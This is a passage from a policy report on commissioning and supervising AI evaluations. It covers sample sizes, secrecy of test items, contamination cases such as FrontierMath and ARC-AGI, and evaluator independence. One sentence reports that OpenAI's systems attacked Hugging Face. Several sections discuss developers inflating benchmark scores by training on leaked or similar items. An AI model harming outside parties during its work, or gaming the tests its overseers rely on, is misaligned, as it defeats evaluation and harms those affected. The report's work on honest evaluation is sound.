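Comparing models item by item also reduces the number of items a test needs. An evaluator comparing two separate sets of answers would need nearly 2,000 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point lead. If both models answer the same items and their results differ on 12% of them, as in the first pattern, about 580 items are enough.

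These calculations assume that the items are independent. If the 500 items are five questions about each of 100 documents, a model that misreads one document may get all five wrong. In the worst case the test has only 100 independent items, and the standard error more than doubles. The evaluator should then treat each document as a single unit. A model can also answer the same item differently from one run to the next. Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it can't make up for having too few items.

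The more models a leaderboard compares, the more chances there are for error. Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would declare a winner in about nine or ten of those pairs. Evaluators can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair, and can group models when the evidence doesn't show which is better. The data often supports only a result such as "one of the top four", which a buyer may find less satisfying than a single winner.

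A lead can also be real but too small to matter. With enough items, an evaluator could detect a half-point difference that few buyers would notice. The protocol should state in advance how large a difference would affect the decision, so that the evaluator can choose enough items to detect it.

### What technical standards settle

Citing a published standard for all this would save a commissioner a lot of work. The closest thing to one in the United States is *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST issued as a draft in January 2026. It covers choosing an evaluation's purpose, running the evaluation and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and leaves the evaluator to choose values such as the number of attempts.

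The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly published the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 in 2022. It covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters, and was not written for agents that play games or fix software over hundreds of steps. A better-known standard from 2023, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A supplier's certificate under it is evidence of orderly management, but not of how well a particular model performs.

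The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission requested them in 2023, and the two bodies missed the original target of April 2025. If the Commission lists a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. Complying with a draft creates no such presumption, so a commissioner should check the edition and legal status of any standard that a bidder cites.

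A general standard is unlikely to settle which tasks represent missed emergencies, how many needless hospital visits are acceptable, or whether to use the standard or the adapted set-up. Eriksson and colleagues argue that regulators need standard methods for deciding which benchmarks to trust, and may not need standard benchmarks at all. This is a reasonable priority, since developers would soon optimise for any single official test. Even with such methods, each commissioner would have to write a detailed protocol for its own test and publish it early enough for developers and outside experts to object before the results are known.

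## Keeping test items secret and current

A commissioner can publish the whole protocol. Publishing the test items too would let outsiders find wrong answers and a skewed selection of questions, but it would also let developers train on the items. Keeping the items secret prevents that training, but the public then has to trust whoever holds them.

Secrecy can hide errors in a test, as it did with FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded. Expert mathematicians vetted its problems, and only twelve are public. In May 2026, well over a year after OpenAI had used FrontierMath scores to promote its o3 model, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to Epoch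 AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If every fatal error made the scoring software reject the right answer, no model could legitimately have scored much above 67% on the old version.

A public benchmark can still have serious faults, as SWE-bench Verified did, but anyone can find them. Almost nobody outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could have found the faults in FrontierMath.

### What to publish and what to hold back

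The usual compromise is to keep live items secret, publish the procedures and some sample items, and release the live items once they are retired. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation in several languages, does most of this. It publishes its methods, all results and ten to twenty sample grammar items per language. The samples were never part of the live test, so they show its style and difficulty without revealing any live items.

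*M-GATE* argues that readers can trust the scores without seeing the live items, because professional annotators have validated the automatic judges. FrontierMath is a warning against relying on that validation, since accurate marking can't correct a faulty question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore proposes releasing some items after a fixed embargo, such as one evaluation cycle, and reserving others for later tests.

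Reserved items also help to check whether a funder benefits from having seen part of the test. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 items then in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved five of the held-out problems (25%) and three of the ones OpenAI had (11%) at least once. The numbers are tiny, but they show no sign that access helped.

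Evaluators can publish more about live items than they usually do. For the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize reports a result for each public game but only a single total for the private ones, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. A numbered list of which private items each model got right, without the items' text, would let outsiders check whether one model's lead over another is due to chance. They could also recalculate every past score if an item later proved faulty.

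### Writing and guarding the items

The commissioner should hire many authors and give each a small part of the specification, so that no single author can leak much. Their contracts should bar them from working for a tested firm while their items are in use, and from pasting drafts into a chatbot. Testing draft items on commercial models, as Humanity's Last Exam did, also sends every candidate item to the developers. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own computers can test the items without disclosing them.

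A second expert should then solve each item without seeing the official answer, and a third should settle disagreements. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes ARC Prize's more elaborate procedure. Ten members of the public try each game, and the designers accept it only if at least two of the ten complete every level at first sight. Software also plays at random to find levels that a model could pass by luck. The designers consider two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

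Few staff need to read the items. Those who run the tests can work with encrypted files, and the evaluator can log every time someone opens one. Human testers could also leak items, so ARC Prize tested people in person on rented computers for its previous benchmark, according to the conference site AI Engineer.

### Recording a fingerprint

Before any model takes the test, the evaluator should compute a cryptographic hash of each item, covering its text, answer and scoring rule, and publish the hash with a date. A hash is a short code that is hard to turn back into text, and changing one comma in the item produces a completely different code. When the evaluator later releases an item, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the evaluator did not alter the item after seeing the results.

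Each item needs its own fingerprint, because outsiders could check a single fingerprint for the whole bank only after the evaluator had released every item. The evaluator should add a long random string to each item before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, someone could guess what a short item contains and check the guess against the published fingerprint. If a live item turns out to be wrong, the evaluator should publish a new fingerprint with the reason for the change.

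A fingerprint doesn't show that an item is fair or that nobody has leaked it. Wohnig and colleagues propose an audit in which reviewers inspect a few live items, chosen using a public source of random numbers and shown as images the reviewers can't copy. The evaluator can't predict which items will be chosen, so it can't prepare a clean sample.

### Running a model without giving away the test

When an evaluator tests a model through the developer's ordinary online service, the developer receives every prompt in readable form. The usual protection is an agreement that the developer will not keep the prompts. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer screen, allows the company running the model to keep only the temporary logs it needs for operation when testing on the private set. The company may not train on the items or have staff read them. If it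 can't guarantee this, the test should not go ahead.

ARC Prize faced that situation in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on condition that it could keep all prompts and answers for 30 days to guard against misuse and cyberattacks. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* explains that the condition overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, with no opt-out. ARC Prize declined to run its private games, and some other evaluators also withheld their prompts, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that with the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic offered customers a system it described as equal in privacy to zero retention. A regulator should negotiate terms for the evaluation itself rather than rely on a standard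 customer agreement, which the developer can change with its next model.

Outsiders can't easily confirm that a developer has kept its promise. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) presents a technical alternative based on a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose contents the hardware keeps encrypted. The evaluator first writes its test against a mock version of the model. The developer then sends its model and the evaluator sends its prompts over encrypted connections into the enclave, where the test runs without either side seeing the other's material. Both sides still have to trust the hardware and the code inside the enclave. For open-weight models, the evaluator can run the test on its own computers.

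### ARC Prize's public and private sets

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. Only a few partners receive the fully private games. ARC Prize requires zero-retention agreements but accepts that the semi-private games may leak gradually.

The best-documented problem with ARC Prize's earlier benchmarks is that a model had evidently learned from ARC material, which could happen without a leak. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The codes also appear in the public tasks, so this doesn't show that anyone exposed the private ones.

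But the private tasks closely resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened, deliberately or not, though they could not measure how much it raised scores.

For ARC-AGI-3, the designers therefore made the private games unlike the public ones. The format is still public, so developers can practise for it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, far above earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained it on similar puzzles, and noted that Opus 5 only tied with two other models on a different private test of puzzle games. This is at most a suspicion, because the two tests may measure different skills.

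ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing models' scores on its public and semi-private games. Developers can train on the public games, so if the gap between the two scores narrows, the semi-private games may have leaked. To interpret the gap, ARC Prize needs to know which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder. The method also stops working once a model solves nearly all the games in both sets.

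### Regular replacement and supervised exams

Some benchmarks replace their items so often that leaks matter less. LiveBench, for example, adds new questions every month based on recent information and publishes them after use. Wohnig and colleagues say it has shown that regular updates slow leakage, but point out that LiveBench depends on one team's willingness to continue.

Replacing old test items with new ones can change scores substantially. ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have been trained on those flaws, so it built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and Sol 5.5%. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.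 The new version also leaves room to measure improvement beyond Astra's score, which the old one did not.

New test items alone do not stop developers from choosing a favourable set-up or hiding bad results. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes an event at which developers submit fixed versions of their models before anyone sees the tasks. Every model then takes the same test in the same set-up, and the organisers must release everything afterwards.

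PeerBench, proposed by Wohnig and colleagues, is a permanent version of a supervised exam. Contributors write secret tests and record a fingerprint of each one, and at least three reviewers rate each test from −1 to 2. Each model answers a test once, and the platform publishes each test when retiring it. Ideally, the tests would exist before the models did, all models would take them at the same time, and nobody would reuse them. The researchers accept that this ideal would require a constant supply of good items and make results from different sittings harder to compare.

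As a compromise, the working prototype mostly tests models as soon as developers ask, so a developer's new model may face items that its previous model has already answered. Wohnig and colleagues admit that this can distort the new model's first score until those items are retired. Their principles also call for a sealed test environment, but the prototype sends the prompts to developers, who run the models on their own systems.

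The scoring rule has a weakness too. PeerBench weights each test by its quality and its author's reputation:

weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × reputation

Reputation counts for at most 2, and a negative weight becomes zero. A test that reviewers rate at −0.5 on average still gets a weight of 0.25, an eighth of the maximum, if its author has the highest reputation. Reviewers gain reputation by agreeing with the consensus, so a reviewer who alone spots a subtle error loses reputation by reporting it. The case for PeerBench rests more on argument than on results from the prototype. A commissioner can still use its fingerprints, random audits and release of retired items without adopting the rest.

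### Linking one version to the next

Replacing items makes it hard to compare scores from different rounds. Examination boards deal with this by repeating some questions. Suppose a March test and a June test each have 300 items, and 60 of them appear in both. Model A scores 70% overall on the March test and Model B scores 66% overall on the June test, but both score 68% on the shared items. Since they did equally well on the same material, the June test was probably about 4 points harder, and B's 66% corresponds to about 70% on the March scale.

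Two models are not enough for a reliable link, because a score on 60 items has a standard error of about 6 points. The evaluator should use results from many models. Adding a fixed number of points also fails near the top of the scale, where a model that scores 98% can't gain another 4. One common solution is the Rasch model, a formula that puts ability and difficulty on the same scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

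If all items are equally hard, raising their difficulty by 0.18 lowers a score of 70% to 66%, but a score of 95% only to 94%.

The shared items are the most exposed, because developers' systems receive them at least twice. A model that has trained on these items will do unusually well on them, which makes the new test look harder than it is and unfairly raises the model's adjusted score. The evaluator should drop any shared item that has become much easier than the others.

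AI evaluators can also compare the difficulty of two versions of a test by giving both to the same models, which examination boards can rarely do with people because they remember the first test. An evaluator can keep several open-weight models on its own computers and run them on every version, without showing the items to any developer. If the models average 4 points lower on the new version, it is an estimated 4 points harder. This estimate may not hold for much stronger models, so including a few of the same items in both versions is still a useful check.

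### When models outgrow the test

New items of the same difficulty will not keep a test useful for long if models improve quickly. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records a score of 30.2% in July, and by September GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% in an adapted set-up. ARC Prize plans a new version roughly once a year, but after six months scores in that set-up had little room left to rise. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% on the original problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems.

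Near the top of the scale, chance and faulty items decide the ranking. Models that score 98% and 99% on 300 items differ by only three answers. If 2% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every item correctly will score 98%, and a perfect score suggests that the model has seen the official answers. If scores rise as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a commissioner that waits for scores of 80% before ordering harder items will probably be too late. It should start designing the next version when it launches the current one, and include some items that no current model can solve.

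A test made of unsolved problems needs no secrecy at first, because nobody knows the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a public test of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none, so the test could not distinguish between those four. As solutions appear, Epoch AI can leave out any problem solved before a model's training cut-off and compare models on the rest. Few other subjects have important open questions whose answers a computer can check.

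### What renewal costs and who could pay

Suppose an evaluator has a bank of 3,000 items and runs four rounds of testing a year, retiring 300 items after each. Without replacements, the bank lasts ten rounds, or two and a half years. If each item costs $500 to write and check, the original bank costs $1.5 million, and replacing 1,200 items a year costs $600,000. The $500 figure is an assumption, and problems that take an expert several days would cost far more.

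A test of 300 items has a margin of error of about 5 points either way for a model that scores 75%. Using and retiring 600 items a round would reduce the margin to about 3.5 points but double the annual cost to $1.2 million.

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. At about nine games a session, ten people's attempts at one game cost roughly $128 before bonuses. Running the models costs much more. ARC Prize's twelve published runs of GPT-6 Astra, at six levels of effort in two set-ups, add up to about $358,500 at retail prices. If 20 models a year shared the $600,000 for new items, each model's share would be $30,000, about the average price of one Astra run.

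Developers can afford these sums, but the terms of their support matter. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and received exclusive access to part of the benchmark. ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies, but it names its donors and gives them no access to the private games. Its staff and board members take no part in decisions about testing a company in which they have a personal interest. This arrangement is much better, although a large donor could still stop giving.

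Wohnig and colleagues suggest that NIST, the industry consortium MLCommons or a new non-profit could host the tests, with modest fees from developers and public money to help academic teams take part. A flat fee of $30,000 would mean little to OpenAI but could keep a small firm out, so fees should rise with revenue. Before the first round, the commissioner should also secure enough funding to replace the whole item bank at least once. Otherwise, a budget cut could leave the evaluator sending the same items to developers' systems repeatedly.

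## Choosing, paying and supervising the evaluator

An evaluator can go easy on a firm that it relies on for money, access or future work, even when the test items are secret and the protocol is sound. The evaluator's staff decide how thoroughly to test a model, which odd results to follow up and how to word the findings, and no protocol can settle all of these choices beforehand. A commissioner therefore needs to know who chose the evaluator, who pays it and what it could lose by publishing unfavourable results.

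Many other industries have already had to decide how to choose, pay and supervise evaluators. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

### Five kinds of evaluator

| Evaluator | Main expertise | Usual funding | Legal power to demand access | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Security threats, dangerous capabilities | Taxes | Varies, often none | National policy |
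| Non-profit | Dangerous capabilities, model behaviour | Donations and grants | None | Donors, and companies' willingness to give access |
| University | Research methods, subject knowledge | Grants, some from AI companies | None | Grants, and whatever access companies offer |
| Commercial tester | Fast, repeated testing of many models | Customers, including tested firms | None | Large customers |
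| Accredited assurance firm | Records, controls, quality of evidence | The audited company | Only what the contract gives | Repeat business |

Government institutes don't need money from the firms they test, but most need their cooperation. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that companies are free to ignore its findings. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the AI Act lets it demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to test it.

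State evaluators also depend on the government of the day. In 2025, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network of institutes has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes the network as having "re-focused" on the science behind evaluations. That science is useful, but a government that supports it may still not want its institute to warn the public about a leading domestic company. Governments may also prefer tests that make foreign models look bad, and they invite that suspicion when they test a rival country's model, as the US did with China's GLM-5.2.

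The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent US Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. A commissioner that uses a state institute should look for one with a multi-year budget and a legal duty to publish, and should insist on the same test for domestic and foreign models.

Non-profits such as METR have much of the expertise in dangerous capabilities. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that a METR spokesperson told Axios it takes no funding from the leading AI companies. But METR acknowledges that companies it has assessed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. It uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so it would lose more than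 one project if the companies withdrew them.

Despite that dependence, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which published another assessment of the company in November. This is good evidence against the idea that non-profits simply write what companies want, although another company might be less tolerant.

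University researchers can often publish what they like, and many have permanent jobs. But they can usually test only the public versions of models, and doing so without the developer's permission can be risky. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators. Academic work can also take months to appear, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

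Commercial testers are faster, but those that sell services to the firms they rank, as Arena does, have a reason to keep those firms happy. Testers whose customers are AI buyers have a better incentive. The contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients, and its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many evaluations measure only performance, not how often models create software vulnerabilities.

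Assurance firms check whether a company's controls exist and work as described. An accreditation body may check the firm's own competence and impartiality. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for firms that certify how companies manage AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that AI needs this kind of discipline. She points out that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies. Her company sells accredited assurance, so she would gain from a rule requiring it. She also accepts that assurance professionals and technical evaluators each lack some of the other's skills.

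A certificate is worth little if the audit covers the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but apparently defined their scope too narrowly to change employers' behaviour much.

A commissioner could have a non-profit or government institute run a test of dangerous capabilities and an assurance firm check the records behind it. A university or commercial tester may do just as well for a market comparison, as long as the commissioner pays and the tester does not also work for the firms it compares.

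### The Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI or work on evaluation policy. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, founded and chairs the Forum, according to its *Governance*. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes it as covering independence, access and transparency.

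AEF-1 requires the tested company to have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake held in it by a competitor of the tested company. The checklist also covers whether any staff on the evaluation simultaneously work for the tested company or a direct competitor.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, deals with evaluators who work inside the companies. More than 200 people eventually signed it. It sets five conditions:

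- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and limit their conflicts of interest. AI companies at the frontier do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make a reward depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and encourages them to report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
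- Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company can remove text only temporarily and only to protect a short list of interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Companies do not retaliate, in court or otherwise, against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, and funding continues in such cases.
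- Evaluators get access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged staff.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 suggest how far practice has followed. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms for six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests of model behaviour.

| The open letter's condition | Transluce's terms |
|---|---|
| No reward that depends on the findings | No payment at all, though OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace |
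| Editorial control | Transluce has it |
| Temporary redactions to protect listed interests | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
| Publication of findings | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Direct contact with the board | Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report |
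| Access equal to that of privileged staff | Not comparable, by Transluce's own account |

The permission to redact non-public information is the weakest of these terms, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can publicly report if redactions affected its conclusions, but readers still can't judge the redacted evidence. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen for legitimate concerns about security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a firm with this power could also turn away a known critic.

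Apollo Research, another of the assessors, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Mowshowitz quotes two further terms. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

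*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, as long as the evaluator can publish after a set deadline whether or not the hole is fixed.

OpenAI responded to criticism of the programme by telling NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). No official body had set a standard, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce plans to report on its pilot using AEF-1.

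### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces their links to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. People involved in the Forum privately pointed him to AEF-1, the only response from their side that he reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) then examines the standard and finds five weaknesses.

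#### Past and future jobs

The checklist covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the tested company, so someone who left it last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about recent years as well. *PNAS*, for example, counts any interest from the 48 months before submission.

Bak-Coleman gives three examples of ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluated. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. A contributor to METR's May 2026 report, which covered OpenAI among others, had recently left OpenAI. A co-author of Transluce's report on mental health, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o, had previously advised OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to that model's safety document.

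None of these examples includes evidence that anyone softened a finding. Bak-Coleman links to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR apparently made the job talks public even though the checklist did not ask about them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts would cover a pending job too. Unlike a specific question about the last four years, though, a general duty leaves evaluators to judge which of their own ties are relevant. Even full disclosure is a poor remedy for job talks, because a person who hopes to work for a company should not be assessing it.

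#### Families and a small field

AEF-1 appears to cover shares that a spouse or dependant holds directly. Bak-Coleman objects that an evaluator could give shares in a company to a sister and then assess that company, and no question on the checklist would reveal it.

A family tie has already caused controversy. OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one of the lead outside investigators of the incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR told Axios that Christiano joined after the investigation had finished. A full disclosure would also include when discussions about his board seat began.

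Curi also reports the usual defence, that AI research is a small field and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to testing their models. This is a fair argument for letting them contribute, but a weaker one for letting them write the conclusions. The American heart associations, which Bak-Coleman cites, separate these roles on the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

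#### Donors

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose whether their donors hold stakes in AI companies. A donor with such a stake could lose money if the evaluator published a damning report. The stake does not determine the direction of any bias, though, because donors who fear an AI catastrophe may prefer evaluators who find danger, or who concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday ones such as discrimination in hiring.

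His map of these connections is a starting point for enquiries, since he made it with extensive help from AI and invites corrections. A commissioner can ask each evaluator to list its main donors and their holdings in AI companies.

#### Hope of future access

AEF-1 also does not resolve an evaluator's fear that it will not be invited back after a critical report. Transluce's pilot begins in early December 2026 and lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not agreed the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating that access with OpenAI while finishing its report on the company. Better disclosure would not remove this problem, which an evaluator can avoid only if its access does not depend on the company's goodwill.

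#### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

AEF-1 forbids control by the tested company but does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* confirms that Goodfire is one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025 as part of a $50 million funding round, according to Goodfire's own announcement.

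Bak-Coleman acknowledges that these facts do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the assessment. The Forum's open letter goes further and says that no frontier company, not just the one being tested, should own or govern embedded evaluators. It doesn't specify whether a small shareholding counts as owning.

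According to OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, Goodfire's work for the company is also intended mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety, rather than to give the public a verdict. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible sale on that scale would give OpenAI far more influence over Goodfire than a minority investment is likely to give Anthropic.

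A regulator could reasonably use Goodfire's technical findings. Before treating Goodfire as an independent evaluator of OpenAI, however, the regulator should know how large Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is, whether it came with a board seat or a right to information, and whether Goodfire's talks with OpenAI could resume. A right to information would also matter for competition, because it might let an investor learn about a rival's models.

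#### Who should enforce the standard

METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, contains a better test than a list of forbidden ties. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. But METR applies this test to itself. Similarly, Transluce and METR helped write AEF-1 and then reported on how their own work compared with it. Professions often write their own codes, and evaluators know better than most where the pressure comes from, but someone else should decide whether they have complied.

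The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from a developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The AI Office discussed the plan with 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its views in October, but these may still change. Each criterion should have its own minimum score, because under a single total, strong expertise could offset a financial tie to a developer.

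### What happened when Gujarat reassigned its auditors

The best evidence on how to fix an auditor's incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a western Indian state that required polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

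In the experiment, 240 plants chosen at random kept the normal system. At the other 233, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the false reports were due to incentives rather than the auditors' skill or character. Plants with the new audits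 also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

#### What carries over to AI

The case for assigning evaluators, rather than letting companies choose them, applies well to AI. Suppose an evaluation pays $400,000, and a company rehires its evaluator 80% of the time after a favourable report but 30% of the time after a critical one. Criticising the company then costs the evaluator an expected $200,000 in future income. If a public body draws the evaluator by lot, the report doesn't affect the evaluator's chance of being hired again, so criticism no longer carries this cost.

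Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so their experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the other two. A commissioner that adopts only one of these changes should not expect the full effect.

Random rechecks may also work less well when there are only a few large evaluations. If the commissioner rechecks a fifth of all results, an evaluator that shades five of them faces a 67% chance that at least one will be rechecked, but the chance is only 20% if it shades a single result. A regulator that commissions three or four evaluations a year should therefore recheck the main result of every one. A second evaluator can do this if the first has kept the exact model version, the settings and the full record of each run.

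Finding out whether a model can help with a cyberattack takes more skill than measuring smoke, which is routine and has a known right answer. An unskilled evaluator will report a low score that makes the model look safe. A lottery to choose the evaluator should therefore include only those who have proved their ability in the field being tested. But if only two qualify, the company can easily guess who will be chosen and try to stay on good terms with both.

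Central payment would also solve less of the problem in AI than in Gujarat, because AI companies can offer evaluators access as well as money. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the developers they assess but still rely on them for access and computing power. A central pool would have to cover the cost of running the models, and the public body would need a legal right of access to them. Gujarat's plants could not opt out of their audits, and the regulator could punish them for breaking pollution limits. Unless regulators have similar powers over AI companies, honest reports may not make AI models safer.

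The Federation of American Scientists proposes something close to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, assign them to companies neutrally and pay for the work from industry fees. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund. The clearinghouse's fees would be opt-in, however, so a company that expected a bad report could stay out. Companies that stayed out could lose access to government contracts, which would give them a reason to join.

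### The warning from credit ratings

Credit ratings show what can happen when the company being evaluated chooses and pays its evaluator. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began to charge the borrowers who issue the bonds.

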